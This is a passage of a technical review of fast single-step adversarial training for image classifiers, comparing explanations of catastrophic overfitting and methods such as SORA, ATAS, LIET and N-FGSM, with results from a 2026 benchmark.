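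Lin and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which a slightly distorted network produces abnormal examples, and training on those examples distorts it further. Leaving the examples out of training slowed the collapse, as this account predicts, but did not prevent it. They concluded that removing abnormal examples does not make the network smoother, so new ones keep appearing.

Their remedy adds a penalty based on the number of abnormal examples, the fall in their loss and the change in the network's output scores. At a radius of 16, it raised robust accuracy under PGD-50 from 0% to 23.87% and added only 1.8% to training time. The tests of its separate parts are informative:

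| Part of the penalty used | Clean | PGD-50, 10 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of abnormal examples | 75.14 | 0.00 |
| Fall in their loss | 77.22 | 0.00 |
| Change in their output scores | 13.61 | 9.77 |
| Number and output scores | 56.65 | 23.29 |
| All three | 64.56 | 23.87 |

The number of abnormal examples could hardly have worked by itself, because a count does not change when the weights change slightly, so it gives no gradient. Most of the benefit came from limiting how far the outputs move during the attack step. This fits both the abnormal-example account and the older view that training fails when the gradient changes too much within the radius.

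### A trigger in the perturbation

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a pattern to training images so that the network later responds to that pattern instead of the picture. A related technique makes images "unlearnable" by adding patterns that reveal their correct labels, so a network trained on them learns the patterns and does poorly on clean pictures. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that single-step training can produce such patterns by accident. They argue that FGSM perturbations for images of the same class share a weak trigger, which the collapsed network processes along a separate path from the picture's own features.

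Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues earlier suggested that a network might collapse because it learns easier features, when they are available, instead of complicated robust ones. They added the easy features to the images, whereas Zhao and colleagues look for them in perturbations computed from the network's own gradients.

If shared class patterns cause the collapse, discouraging them should prevent it. Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and rewarded the network when new perturbations differed from it. At a radius of 16 on CIFAR-10, random-start FGSM training then finished with 21.00% accuracy under PGD-50 instead of zero. However, the perturbations formed clear groups by class in a healthy network but overlapped in the collapsed one. Zhao and colleagues take the overlap as a sign of the separate path and say that triggers make up only a small part of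 the perturbations. This makes the account harder to test, since either clear or overlapping groups could fit it.

If this account is right, training on clean images should weaken the trigger, as it does in networks with planted backdoors. One epoch of clean training after a collapse restored robustness, and all three runs finished at about 22% accuracy under PGD-50. But the collapse tended to return once FGSM training resumed, presumably because FGSM kept producing new triggers.

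As a more lasting remedy, Zhao and colleagues penalised weights that were unusually far from the average magnitude in their layer. All three runs stayed robust, with final accuracies of 22.70% under PGD-50 and 15.70% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack score is about three points below N-FGSM's at the same radius, although the set-ups differed.

### Losing features that classes share

Cars and trucks both have wheels, so a network that recognises wheels can rule out cats and birds but must still tell the two vehicles apart. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, argue that such shared features help a network resist attacks, but that training eventually discourages them because wheels in a picture of a car also raise the score for "truck".

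To measure how much a network relies on the same features for several classes, Wei and colleagues multiplied each feature in its last layer by that feature's weight for a given class. They averaged the results over attacked test images of that class to get one vector per class, then added up the positive cosine similarities between the vectors of different classes. A higher total means more reliance on shared features.

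In multi-step training on CIFAR-10, this total fell from 25.6 when the network was most robust to 9.0 at the end, after robust overfitting had lowered accuracy from 47.8% to 42.5%. In single-step training, it fell to 2.1 after a collapse. Wei and colleagues conclude that both kinds of overfitting involve losing shared features, and that a collapsed network loses almost all of them.

This shows that the features disappear, but not that their loss starts the collapse. The order of events is unknown because Wei and colleagues compared only an early epoch, the best checkpoint and a checkpoint after the collapse. Networks without adversarial training also have low totals, so a low total may be typical of networks that are not robust. Wei and colleagues' theory also predicts that label smoothing preserves shared features by reducing the penalty for a high score for another class. But all three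 of Pan's zero-start runs collapsed despite strong label smoothing, so smoothing is not enough to protect single-step training.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Several of these observations could describe the same event. Once the FGSM direction is unrelated to the PGD direction, many FGSM steps will fail to raise the loss, and some will lower it, producing abnormal examples. The network then trains on images that are almost as easy as clean ones. Clean accuracy can rise, but training does little to preserve robust features, including those that classes share.

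If the attack has merely become harmless, as Pan suggests, a collapsed network should classify FGSM images about as well as clean ones. If the perturbation contains a useful trigger, the network should classify FGSM images better than clean ones. On CIFAR-100, the collapsed network of Zhao and colleagues classified 47.41% of FGSM test images correctly and only 39.40% of clean ones, and the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues also did better on FGSM images. But on CIFAR-10, the collapsed network of Zhao and colleagues did worse on FGSM images, at 76.62% compared with 80.80% on clean ones. Triggers may therefore strengthen some collapses without being necessary for all.

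Researchers also disagree about which layers matter. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, found that the early layers became sensitive first and that their largest weights helped the network resist FGSM. Removing the largest 10% of weights from the first five layers lowered accuracy under FGSM by 22 points, but raised it under PGD to only 2.65%. Pan found most of the weight change in the later layers, but these contain over 90% of the weights in an 18-layer residual network, so even an evenly spread change would fall mostly there.

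The two findings are compatible, because early layers can be more sensitive while later ones change more in total. Neither group of layers seems to account for the whole collapse. When Pan restored the most heavily changed groups of weights to their earlier values, validation accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 4.3% to 13.3%, far below the 40.9% before the collapse. When Zhao and colleagues used clean training for the early layers alone, random-start FGSM training still collapsed in all three runs.

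The accounts disagree most about what moves the weights. Pan describes passive drift that nothing corrects, while the vicious circle of abnormal examples is an active process that accelerates. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2026) also describes an active instability, which it attributes to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian. This matrix of second derivatives measures how much a small change to the image alters the gradient for the weights, so small perturbations affect training more as it grows.

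Pan's own results suggest that something actively pushes the weights out of the robust region during zero-start FGSM training. All three runs collapsed within about two epochs of each other, whereas weights wandering at random would be expected to leave the region at widely different times. Training also headed towards collapse again after repeated resets. The flat training loss can explain why the weights do not return by themselves, even if something else pushes them out.

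## Reusing the weight-update gradient to choose the step size: SORA

Free training takes its next attack step from the same backward pass that updates the weights. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, ICML 2026) gets a gradient in the same way but uses it to set the length of the attack step. The method shortens the step when the loss becomes more curved. It makes two full passes per minibatch, the same as random-start FGSM training.

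### Comparing two gradients

Single-step training computes a pixel gradient g for the attack in its first full pass and the weight gradient in its second. Extending the second backward computation by one layer, to the altered picture itself, also gives a second pixel gradient g′ at almost no cost. PertAlign, short for perturbation alignment, is the cosine similarity between the two:

$$\text{PertAlign} = \cos(g,\, g')$$

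If the loss is linear between the two points, the gradients are identical and PertAlign is 1. If the loss is curved, the gradient usually turns along the way and PertAlign falls. For a short step of size α, Teymourian and colleagues derive

$$1 - \text{PertAlign} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hp)_{\perp}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}, \qquad p = \operatorname{sign}(g)$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives and ⊥ marks the part of Hp at right angles to g. Doubling the step therefore quadruples the misalignment.

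PertAlign compares gradients along the attack's own direction, where the loss tends to curve more than along the random direction GradAlign uses. PertAlign is also only a measurement, so it needs no double backpropagation.

In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at about minibatch 3,775, and accuracy under FGSM and under PGD visibly separated at about minibatch 3,825. PertAlign therefore gave about 50 minibatches of warning, or an eighth of an epoch. Teymourian and colleagues write that it gives earlier warning than other indicators, but in their appendix GradAlign and the change in ELLE, a penalty on departures from linearity, start to fall at the same time. PertAlign's advantage is that it needs no extra passes.

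The number of abnormal adversarial examples rose only after the two accuracies had separated, although Lin and colleagues had seen a few such examples before a collapse. Pan's comparison of the FGSM and PGD directions gave a longer warning (200 to 300 minibatches), but it requires a PGD attack.

### Overfitting to one perturbation size

A robust network should do worse as the attacker's radius grows. Teymourian and colleagues found a different pattern in a network that had collapsed during FGSM training at a radius of 8. The table compares that network with one that stayed robust.

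| Test radius | Collapsed network, FGSM | Collapsed network, PGD | Random-start FGSM network, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.17 | 0.19 | 72.47 |
| 5 | 91.33 | 0.04 | 64.77 |
| 9 | 58.07 | 0.04 | 49.29 |
| 13 | 49.33 | 0.07 | 38.17 |
| 17 | 41.18 | 0.04 | 30.17 |

The collapsed network resists an FGSM step of 5 units far better than one of 3. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, after the symbol for the radius. In FGSM training, every altered picture lies the same distance from its clean version, so the network can reduce the loss at that distance while leaving it high at some shorter distances. PGD finds these high-loss points because it takes shorter steps.

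Training with a larger radius moved the peak in FGSM accuracy to a larger step size, as this account predicts. But the peak does not fall exactly at the training radius. Across three runs, accuracy averaged 69.65% under an FGSM step of 8, well below the 91.33% at 5. The network seems to have fitted a range of step sizes rather than a single one.

The curves also come from networks that have already collapsed, so they may show a consequence of the collapse rather than its cause. A fixed size alone is not enough to cause collapse, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion pushed every pixel change in PGD-10 training to the full radius and the network stayed robust. Teymourian and colleagues allow for this, since they attribute collapse to a fixed size combined with too little variety in direction.

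### How SORA sets the step

The best step size depends on how quickly the loss stops rising along the attack direction. The slope in that direction is the sum of the absolute gradient values, ‖g‖₁, at the start of the step and p·g′ at the end. Their ratio is the share of the slope that remains:

$$r = \frac{p \cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

Suppose a two-pixel picture has gradients of 0.3 and −0.2, so the slope along the signs is 0.5. After a step of 8 units, the gradients are 0.1 and −0.15 and the slope is 0.25, so r is 0.5. If the slope keeps falling at the same rate, the loss peaks at 16 units and falls beyond that. In general, under this assumption, the peak is at α/(1 − r) for a step of α. This calculation uses r rather than PertAlign because PertAlign is a cosine, which ignores changes in the gradient's length.

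SORA makes two changes to this formula. It replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and it replaces r with a running average v over recent minibatches:

$$\alpha^* = \min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big), \qquad v \leftarrow 0.95\,v + 0.05\,r$$

The maximum α_max is twice the radius. If v reaches 1 or more, SORA uses the maximum. Training handles each minibatch as follows:

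1. Shift every pixel value by random noise between −ε and ε.
2. Run a full pass on the shifted pictures to get g.
3. For every pixel value, draw a step size at random between 0 and α* and move that far in the direction of the gradient's sign. Clip the result only to the valid pixel range.
4. Run a second full pass on the altered pictures, update the weights and keep g′.
5. Update v and set α* for the next minibatch.

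With a radius of 8/255, α_max is 16/255. The table converts the step sizes to units on the 0-to-255 scale.

| v | 0.02/(1 − v), in units | α* | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 16 | 8 |

The maximum applies whenever v is above about 0.68. Because the numerator is fixed, α* is a cautious approximation of the best step under the quadratic model. In the two-pixel example, the peak lies at 16 units, but v = 0.5 gives an α* of only 10.2.

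Like N-FGSM, SORA does not clip the perturbation to the radius, so a pixel can be 24 units from its clean value. At the maximum α*, the typical (root-mean-square) change is about 10.3 units, compared with 8 for zero-start FGSM and 12.2 for N-FGSM.

### Using the last minibatch's curvature

Choosing the best step for the current minibatch would require computing g′ before deciding where to evaluate it, which would take a third full pass. SORA avoids this by using the value from previous minibatches. Teymourian and colleagues justify this by arguing that one weight update changes the network only slightly and that all minibatches come from the same distribution. Free training relies on a similar assumption when it attacks with a gradient from before the latest update.

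If r suddenly fell from 0.99 to zero, v would drop below 0.68 after eight minibatches and the steps would begin to shorten. This delay is short compared with the 50-minibatch warning.

Using a single α* for every picture also assumes that a collapse affects the whole training set at once, and Teymourian and colleagues cite Wong and colleagues' observation that it does. But Pan found that some pictures lose robustness earlier than others, and an average over all pictures may be slow to reflect those early losses.

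On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step for almost all of training, so its adaptive rule was mostly inactive. In effect, the method there was a random start followed by random steps of up to 16 units.

### Results on medical images and ImageNet-100

The rule was much more active on PathMNIST, a set of 28 × 28 colour images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Teymourian and colleagues trained an 18-layer network at a radius of 8, with three seeds. The numbers of passes in the table are totals for the whole training run.

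| Training | Passes per minibatch | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 60 | 60.34 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| N-FGSM | 60 | 74.86 | 18.84 | 1.90 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 70.35 | 39.06 | 31.62 |
| SORA | 60 | 84.88 | 43.56 | 35.54 |
| PGD-2 | 90 | 83.49 | 47.50 | 40.84 |
| PGD-10 | 330 | 77.62 | 54.47 | 50.70 |

A network that gave every picture the same answer could score 18.64% under any attack, so N-FGSM's 1.90% is a complete failure. SORA beat N-FGSM by nearly 34 points but free training by only four. ELLE scored 34.60%, coming within a point of SORA, but took about twice as long to train. On SENet-18, a different 18-layer network, ELLE beat SORA by five points.

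The multi-step results make it hard to conclude that one step is enough on this data set. PGD-2 needs only 50% more passes than SORA and was 5.3 points more robust, though its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower. PGD-10 was 15 points more robust than SORA.

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.52% for N-FGSM and 17.18% for the method of Lin and colleagues, which penalises abnormal examples. SORA's lead over N-FGSM was larger in clean accuracy, at 57.26% compared with 49.38%. Teymourian and colleagues ran this experiment only once because it took so much computation, so SORA's 1.4-point lead over Lin and colleagues' method under AutoAttack could be due to chance.

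N-FGSM can work well on some medical images. On TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale kidney-cell images, it was slightly more robust than SORA with all four networks at a radius of 3. With the 18-layer network from the table above, N-FGSM scored 48.15% and SORA 47.06%, while random-start FGSM training collapsed to 0.12%.

### Free training in the same experiments

Free training used eight replays, ten runs through the data and a maximum learning rate of 0.04, the value Wong and colleagues recommended. The next table gives the lowest and highest AutoAttack scores across four network designs, each averaged over three seeds.

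| Data set | Random-start FGSM | Free, m = 8 | SORA | PGD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00–42.48 | 42.09–44.28 | 43.82–44.96 | 42.24–42.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.00–5.71 | 19.30–20.99 | 21.56–23.77 | 20.55–22.29 |
| PathMNIST | 1.03–1.50 | 25.52–31.62 | 31.73–38.94 | 38.68–43.50 |

Random-start FGSM training lost some or all of its robustness in 11 of the 12 combinations of data set and network. Free training kept a substantial part of its robustness in all 12, although its scores on PathMNIST varied more between seeds. SORA was more robust than free training every time, by 0.7 to 13.4 points, and had higher clean accuracy.

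Free training should take about a third longer than SORA, because it makes 80 full passes on each minibatch and SORA makes 60. Teymourian and colleagues plot the training times but don't give a number for free training. Huang and colleagues used the same pass counts to train an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Free training took about 20 minutes, and random-start FGSM training took 13.

### Which parts of SORA matter

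Teymourian and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and retrained the 18-layer network on PathMNIST.

| Version | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.69 | 57.51 | 45.56 |
| No random sampling of steps | 85.67 | 58.89 | 45.35 |
| Clamped step size | 86.82 | 52.02 | 34.08 |
| No adaptive step size | 89.93 | 28.30 | 17.23 |

Adapting the step size matters most, since removing the adaptation lowered robust accuracy by 28 points. Drawing a different step size for each pixel made almost no difference. This comparison therefore gives little support to Teymourian and colleagues' conclusion that varying the step size greatly improves robustness, or to the idea of overfitting to one size. It does not rule out such overfitting, because the random start still varied the perturbations in every version.

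### An earlier adaptive step: ATAS

In 2022, Huang and colleagues set each picture's step size based on the size of its gradient. They suspected that pictures with large gradients cause catastrophic overfitting, because the loss on those pictures is more sensitive to perturbations. To test this, they ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures by average gradient size and trained networks on different subsets for the same number of updates. No subset caused catastrophic overfitting at a step size of 10, but as they increased the step size, the pictures with large gradients caused it first.

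Their method, ATAS, keeps a running average u of each picture's squared gradient length and sets the step to

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\gamma}{c + \sqrt{u_i}}$$

With Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings (c = 0.01 and γ/c = 16/255), the step is 8 units for a picture whose typical gradient length is 0.01 and 4 units for one whose length is 0.03. Like ATTA, ATAS starts from the picture's stored perturbation. To make storing perturbations practical on ImageNet, they shrank them from 224 × 224 to 32 × 32 pixels, which takes 49 times less memory.

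ATTA and ATAS differ only in the step size, so comparing them isolates its effect. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the adaptive step raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.51% to 45.38%. PGD-10 training reached 45.97% but took four times as long.

The size of a gradient shows how steep the loss is, while SORA measures how quickly the steepness changes. That rate of change is closer to what makes a single step fail, because FGSM has no difficulty with a steep but linear loss. However, ATAS can shorten the step for a few vulnerable images and leave the rest unchanged.

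### Tuning as a hidden cost

Teymourian and colleagues argue that a method isn't fast if developers must train several networks to find settings that work. They tried seven combinations of noise and step size for N-FGSM on PathMNIST, and halving the step raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 18.84% to 37.08%. Each run took 60 passes per minibatch, so the search took 420. One run of PGD-10 training takes 330 and reached 54.47%. The setting that did better on PathMNIST lowered N-FGSM's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%.

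SORA used the same settings everywhere, so a developer with a new data set might avoid this search. But Teymourian and colleagues chose two of those settings, the 0.02 in the numerator and the speed of the running average, using PathMNIST, the data set where SORA has its largest lead. They tried 27 combinations and kept the one with the second-highest robust accuracy. SORA was sensitive to tuning on this data set, where replacing 0.02 with 0.05 lowered robust accuracy from 45.56% to 19.90%.

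The main comparison on PathMNIST uses N-FGSM with its CIFAR-10 settings. With the tuned settings, SORA's lead under PGD-10 would shrink from 24.7 points to 6.5. Teymourian and colleagues say they spent at least as much time tuning many of the other methods as their own, and they did search settings for five of them. Their search for GradAlign found no settings that worked, but it stopped at a penalty strength of 1.0, half the strength Andriushchenko and Flammarion used at a radius of 16. They report no search for free training.

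Teymourian and colleagues did not tune SORA on TissueMNIST or ImageNet-100, so these data sets are a fairer test of fixed settings. SORA stayed robust on both, as did N-FGSM with its usual settings. The evidence that N-FGSM needs tuning for each data set therefore comes mainly from PathMNIST.

Even with the recommended settings, a method's score can depend heavily on who runs it. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, Huang and colleagues measured 45.38% under AutoAttack for ATAS, but Teymourian and colleagues measured 38.06%. The second network was six points more accurate on clean pictures. Leaving stored perturbations unaligned with the cropped pictures had a similar effect on ATTA, so Teymourian and colleagues' code may have this problem. For free training, Huang and colleagues reported the lower score, 36.00% against 42.10%, although both groups used the same number of replays and epochs.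 These differences are larger than most gaps between competing methods on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao built their benchmark because such differences in training conditions make it unclear whether a reported gain comes from the method.

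## Twenty-one methods under one protocol: the 2026 FastAT Benchmark

To remove such differences, Pan and Yao rewrote 21 methods in a single codebase and trained them under the same conditions. The methods were 18 single-step methods, free training, and PGD training with and without weight averaging. N-FGSM, which adds strong noise before its single step, was more robust than free training on all three data sets and took almost the same time. The best single-step methods were nearly as robust as PGD training with weight averaging and took about 40% of the time.

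### The shared protocol

Public rankings of robust networks usually let each entry choose its own network, schedule and data. Some leading entries train on hundreds of millions of generated images, so a high rank may have little to do with the training method. Pan and Yao allowed no extra data and fixed the rest of the set-up:

- An 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant of it for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels.
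- 100 epochs with minibatches of 128 pictures and a learning rate that rises and falls once.
- Label smoothing and weight averaging.
- Three runs of each method with different random seeds.

They set aside 1,000 training images for validation (2,000 on Tiny-ImageNet) and kept the version of each network that was most accurate on them under PGD-10. The final tests used PGD with up to 50 steps, AutoAttack, and CR Attack, a newer attack that nearly always gives scores within a few tenths of a point of AutoAttack's. The perturbation radius was 8 throughout. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation over the three seeds.

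| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-start FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 |
| Free | 44.34 ± 0.17 | 21.76 ± 0.25 | 13.51 ± 0.12 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 |
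| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 |
| PGD, no averaging | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 |
| PGD, averaged | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |

The ranking of the methods depends on the attack used to evaluate them. On CIFAR-10, LIET is 1.8 points ahead of averaged PGD training under PGD-50 but half a point behind it under AutoAttack. The accuracy of SSAT, a single-step method that checks several points along the attack step, falls from 51.46% under PGD-50 to 38.33% under AutoAttack.

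### How long free training ran

Pan and Yao do not state how many replays free training used or how they counted its epochs. It probably made about 200 full passes in total, because it took 1,979 seconds on CIFAR-10, close to the 1,902 seconds for random-start FGSM training and 1,941 for N-FGSM, which both make two full passes per minibatch for 100 epochs. With eight replays, 200 passes would be 25 runs through the data. Making 100 runs with eight replays each would have taken about four times as long.

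Eight replays is a reasonable guess, because an earlier paper by Pan, Li and Yao, *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024), lists free training with m = 8.

If the guess is right, free training used 25 random crops of each image, while the other methods used 100. The scores fit this explanation. On Tiny-ImageNet, free training classified 36.06% of clean images correctly, compared with 47.50% for N-FGSM. AutoAttack left 37% of free training's correct answers intact and 40% of N-FGSM's. Most of the five-point gap in robust accuracy therefore comes from lower accuracy on clean images, and only a little from weaker resistance to attacks.

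The missing settings matter because published AutoAttack results for free training on CIFAR-10, all with an 18-layer network, range from 36.00% to 47.43%. The highest is within half a point of N-FGSM's score in the benchmark.

### Averaged PGD training as the reference

On CIFAR-10, free training scored 44.34% and PGD training scored 44.33%, and free training took less than a third of the time. But the comparison favors free training because it and all the single-step methods used weight averaging, which this PGD entry did not.

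Averaging raised the robust accuracy of PGD training by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it added only 1% to the training time. A developer who has enough compute for PGD training has no reason to leave out averaging, so the averaged version is the right baseline.

LIET scores 0.50 points lower than that version on CIFAR-10, 0.26 lower on CIFAR-100 and 0.11 higher on Tiny-ImageNet. Given the spread between seeds, only the CIFAR-10 difference is clearly larger than chance variation. Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or even surpass PGD training. The results support "match" for robust accuracy at this radius, but only weakly support "surpass".

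LIET and averaged PGD training are less evenly matched on clean accuracy. LIET classified 80.68% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 82.36% for PGD training. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 50.47% and 57.62%, and on Tiny-ImageNet they were 44.80% and 48.07%.

The methods also tend to protect the same images. Pan compared 16 healthy networks on 500 validation images and found an average rank correlation of 0.82 between the images that survived AutoAttack. Much of this agreement probably reflects how hard the images are to classify, since a ranking based on clean images alone gave 0.79.

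### How checkpoint selection hides collapses

The benchmark reports the best version from the whole run, so if a run collapses in epoch 60, its score can come from epoch 59. Pan and colleagues tested both the best and the final versions in 2024, using a 110-epoch schedule. Their AutoAttack scores, averaged over three runs, show how much the choice matters:

| Training | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, final | Tiny-ImageNet, best | Tiny-ImageNet, final |
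|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 46.14 | 0.00 | 16.32 | 0.02 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 48.47 | 47.96 | 16.05 | 0.00 |
| Free, m = 8 | 42.17 | 41.17 | 9.28 | 7.34 |
| FGSM-PGI | 48.97 | 48.76 | 17.56 | 15.50 |
| PGD | 48.68 | 48.93 | 16.00 | 12.84 |

On CIFAR-10, the best checkpoint from random-start FGSM training was four points more robust than the best from free training. By the final checkpoint, random-start FGSM had lost all its robustness, while free training had lost only one point. GradAlign also collapsed on Tiny-ImageNet.

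Choosing the best version is legitimate because a developer can do it too, but the resulting score does not show whether the method is stable. In each of the 11 CIFAR-10 runs that Pan examined, validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell by more than 30 points in one epoch and then stayed below 10% for three more. Few of these collapses are visible in the benchmark's final scores.

Zero-start FGSM training is the clearest case. When Pan retrained it under the same protocol, the weights collapsed in all three runs by epoch 21, even though the method's score of 37.28% varies by only 0.30 points between seeds. Weight averaging and checkpoint selection together preserved a network from early in training, which probably also explains the method's low clean accuracy of 69.17%.

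Pan and Yao applied weight averaging to every method and argue that it therefore gives none of them an advantage. But averaging helps a method whose weights collapse much more than one whose weights stay robust, so the benchmark makes unstable methods look better than they would in a plain training run.

Selecting by accuracy under PGD-10 can also pick a network that has already lost its robustness. ELLE, which penalises departures from linearity, averaged 50.74% under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. If two of the three seeds did about equally well, the third must have scored roughly 47% under PGD-10 and 3% under AutoAttack. Gradient masking would produce this pattern, and selecting by PGD-10 accuracy would not detect it.

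### Reading a spread of 5.33 points

Random-start FGSM training scored 43.09 ± 5.33% on CIFAR-10. If two seeds did about equally well and one did worse, that standard deviation implies scores of about 46%, 46% and 37%, none of them close to the average. The lowest is close to the score of zero-start FGSM training, which would make sense if the low-scoring run collapsed early and the benchmark kept a version of the model from before the collapse.

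Free training's average is 1.3 points higher, but that lead could easily disappear with three other seeds. On this reading, a typical run of random-start FGSM training is almost two points more robust than free training, and an unlucky one is seven points less robust. Free training's advantage on CIFAR-10 is that its results hardly vary. It lacks this advantage on Tiny-ImageNet, where random-start FGSM training was 2.8 points more robust and varied by only 0.67 points.

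N-FGSM's lead over free training is more reliable, because it is at least three points on every data set and neither method varied by more than half a point between runs.

Three runs can estimate the average of a stable method, but they are too few to detect rare failures. The small spreads of N-FGSM, FGSM-PGI and LIET are encouraging, but these methods could still collapse occasionally.

### LIET and shared perturbations

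Pan, Tang and colleagues introduced LIET, the most robust single-step method in the table, in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025). They found that after a collapse, some perturbations contain information about the label, so adding one to a different picture makes the network much more likely to predict the intended class. A network can then classify its training examples by the perturbation instead of the picture, as in the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues described in 2016.

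LIET tries to remove this information before it builds up:

1. Every few minibatches, compute one FGSM perturbation for each class on a plain grey image. The image has no content, so the perturbation reflects what the network associates with the class.
2. For each training picture, add or subtract the perturbation of its class, choosing at random.
3. Take an FGSM step from that point and train on the result.

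The starting point already contains the class pattern or its opposite, which is meant to leave less label information in the step itself. LIET also uses uneven label smoothing and penalises differences between the network's outputs for the clean and altered pictures. FGSM-PGI's similar penalty prevented a collapse even with random starts, so we cannot tell from LIET's score how much the class patterns contribute.

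LIET saves memory by storing one perturbation per class, while FGSM-PGI stores perturbations for every training image. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-PGI's peak memory was 18.57 GB. LIET's was 4.61 GB, about as much as random-start FGSM training uses.

Pan and colleagues had already found that separate perturbations for each picture are unnecessary. Random cropping and mirroring change a picture every time it comes up, so FGSM-PGI accumulates a perturbation that works on many versions of it. In their tests, ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations lost much of their effect when the picture was cropped differently, but FGSM-PGI's stored ones did not. Pan and colleagues replaced the full store with a small shared set, 50 perturbations on CIFAR-10, and used the network's features to choose which one each picture starts from. In the benchmark, this version scored 49.73% on CIFAR-10, within 0.2 points of FGSM-PGI,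 and needed only 4.60 GB of memory on Tiny-ImageNet.

### What the time figures compare

| Training | CIFAR-10, seconds | Tiny-ImageNet, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 1,902 | 8,129 |
| Free | 1,979 | 8,293 |
| N-FGSM | 1,941 | 8,163 |
| LIET | 2,605 | 11,463 |
| FGSM-PGI | 2,647 | 11,200 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 5,612 | 35,944 |
| PGD, averaged | 7,027 | 28,573 |

On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM trains 3.6 times as fast as averaged PGD training, and LIET trains 2.7 times as fast. GradAlign's penalty is so slow to compute that training with it on Tiny-ImageNet took 26% longer than PGD training, and the resulting model was less robust.

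FGSM-RS-CS, a variant of random-start FGSM training designed to converge more smoothly, was the fastest method on CIFAR-10. It reached 48.64% in 1,824 seconds, almost a percentage point more than N-FGSM. On Tiny-ImageNet it took 23% longer than N-FGSM and was no more robust, so the best fast method depends on the data set.

The comparison with PGD training is less direct, because the benchmark gives every method 100 epochs rather than equal time. In the time LIET needs on CIFAR-10, PGD training could run for about 37 epochs. Wong and colleagues obtained a robust network from 40 epochs of PGD-7 training in 2020, so a shorter PGD run might lose little. Pan and Yao did not test one, nor did they include PGD-2, which beat N-FGSM at this radius in de Jorge and colleagues' tests. The benchmark therefore shows that single-step methods need less computation than a long multi-step run, but not that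 they are the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

### Fixed settings can favour some methods

A shared schedule removes one source of unfairness but can introduce another, because it may suit some methods better than others. Pan is an author of the benchmark, LIET and the shared-perturbation methods, and LIET's developers designed it with nearly the same schedule, averaging and validation sets that the benchmark uses. The benchmark tested other methods under conditions that differed from the ones their developers had chosen.

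NuAT, the source of the nuclear-norm penalty in Pan's reset method, was the most robust single-step method on CIFAR-10, at 50.10%, but scored 14.41% on CIFAR-100 and 10.20% on Tiny-ImageNet. These low scores may come from fixed settings rather than the method itself. Pan's method scored only 11.20% on CIFAR-100 with the penalty strength that worked on CIFAR-10, but overtook averaged PGD training there once Pan cut this penalty to about a third and strengthened the other one.

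*SORA* proposes that a fast method should not need new settings for each data set, but NuAT needs them. The benchmark measures how well each method performs with the settings chosen for it, so its results are more useful to someone planning a similar run than to someone with different data.

### Larger networks, perturbations and images

All the benchmark's networks have 18 layers, and the ranking of methods can change with a larger network. LIET's developers also trained a much wider 28-layer network with each method. On CIFAR-10, LIET reached 53.15% under AutoAttack, FGSM-PGI 52.99%, N-FGSM 50.31% and free training 46.30%, while random-start FGSM training had no robustness left. On CIFAR-100, FGSM-PGI fell to 1.54%, but LIET, N-FGSM and free training stayed robust. Each method was run only once, so the collapses are more informative than the small differences between the successful runs.

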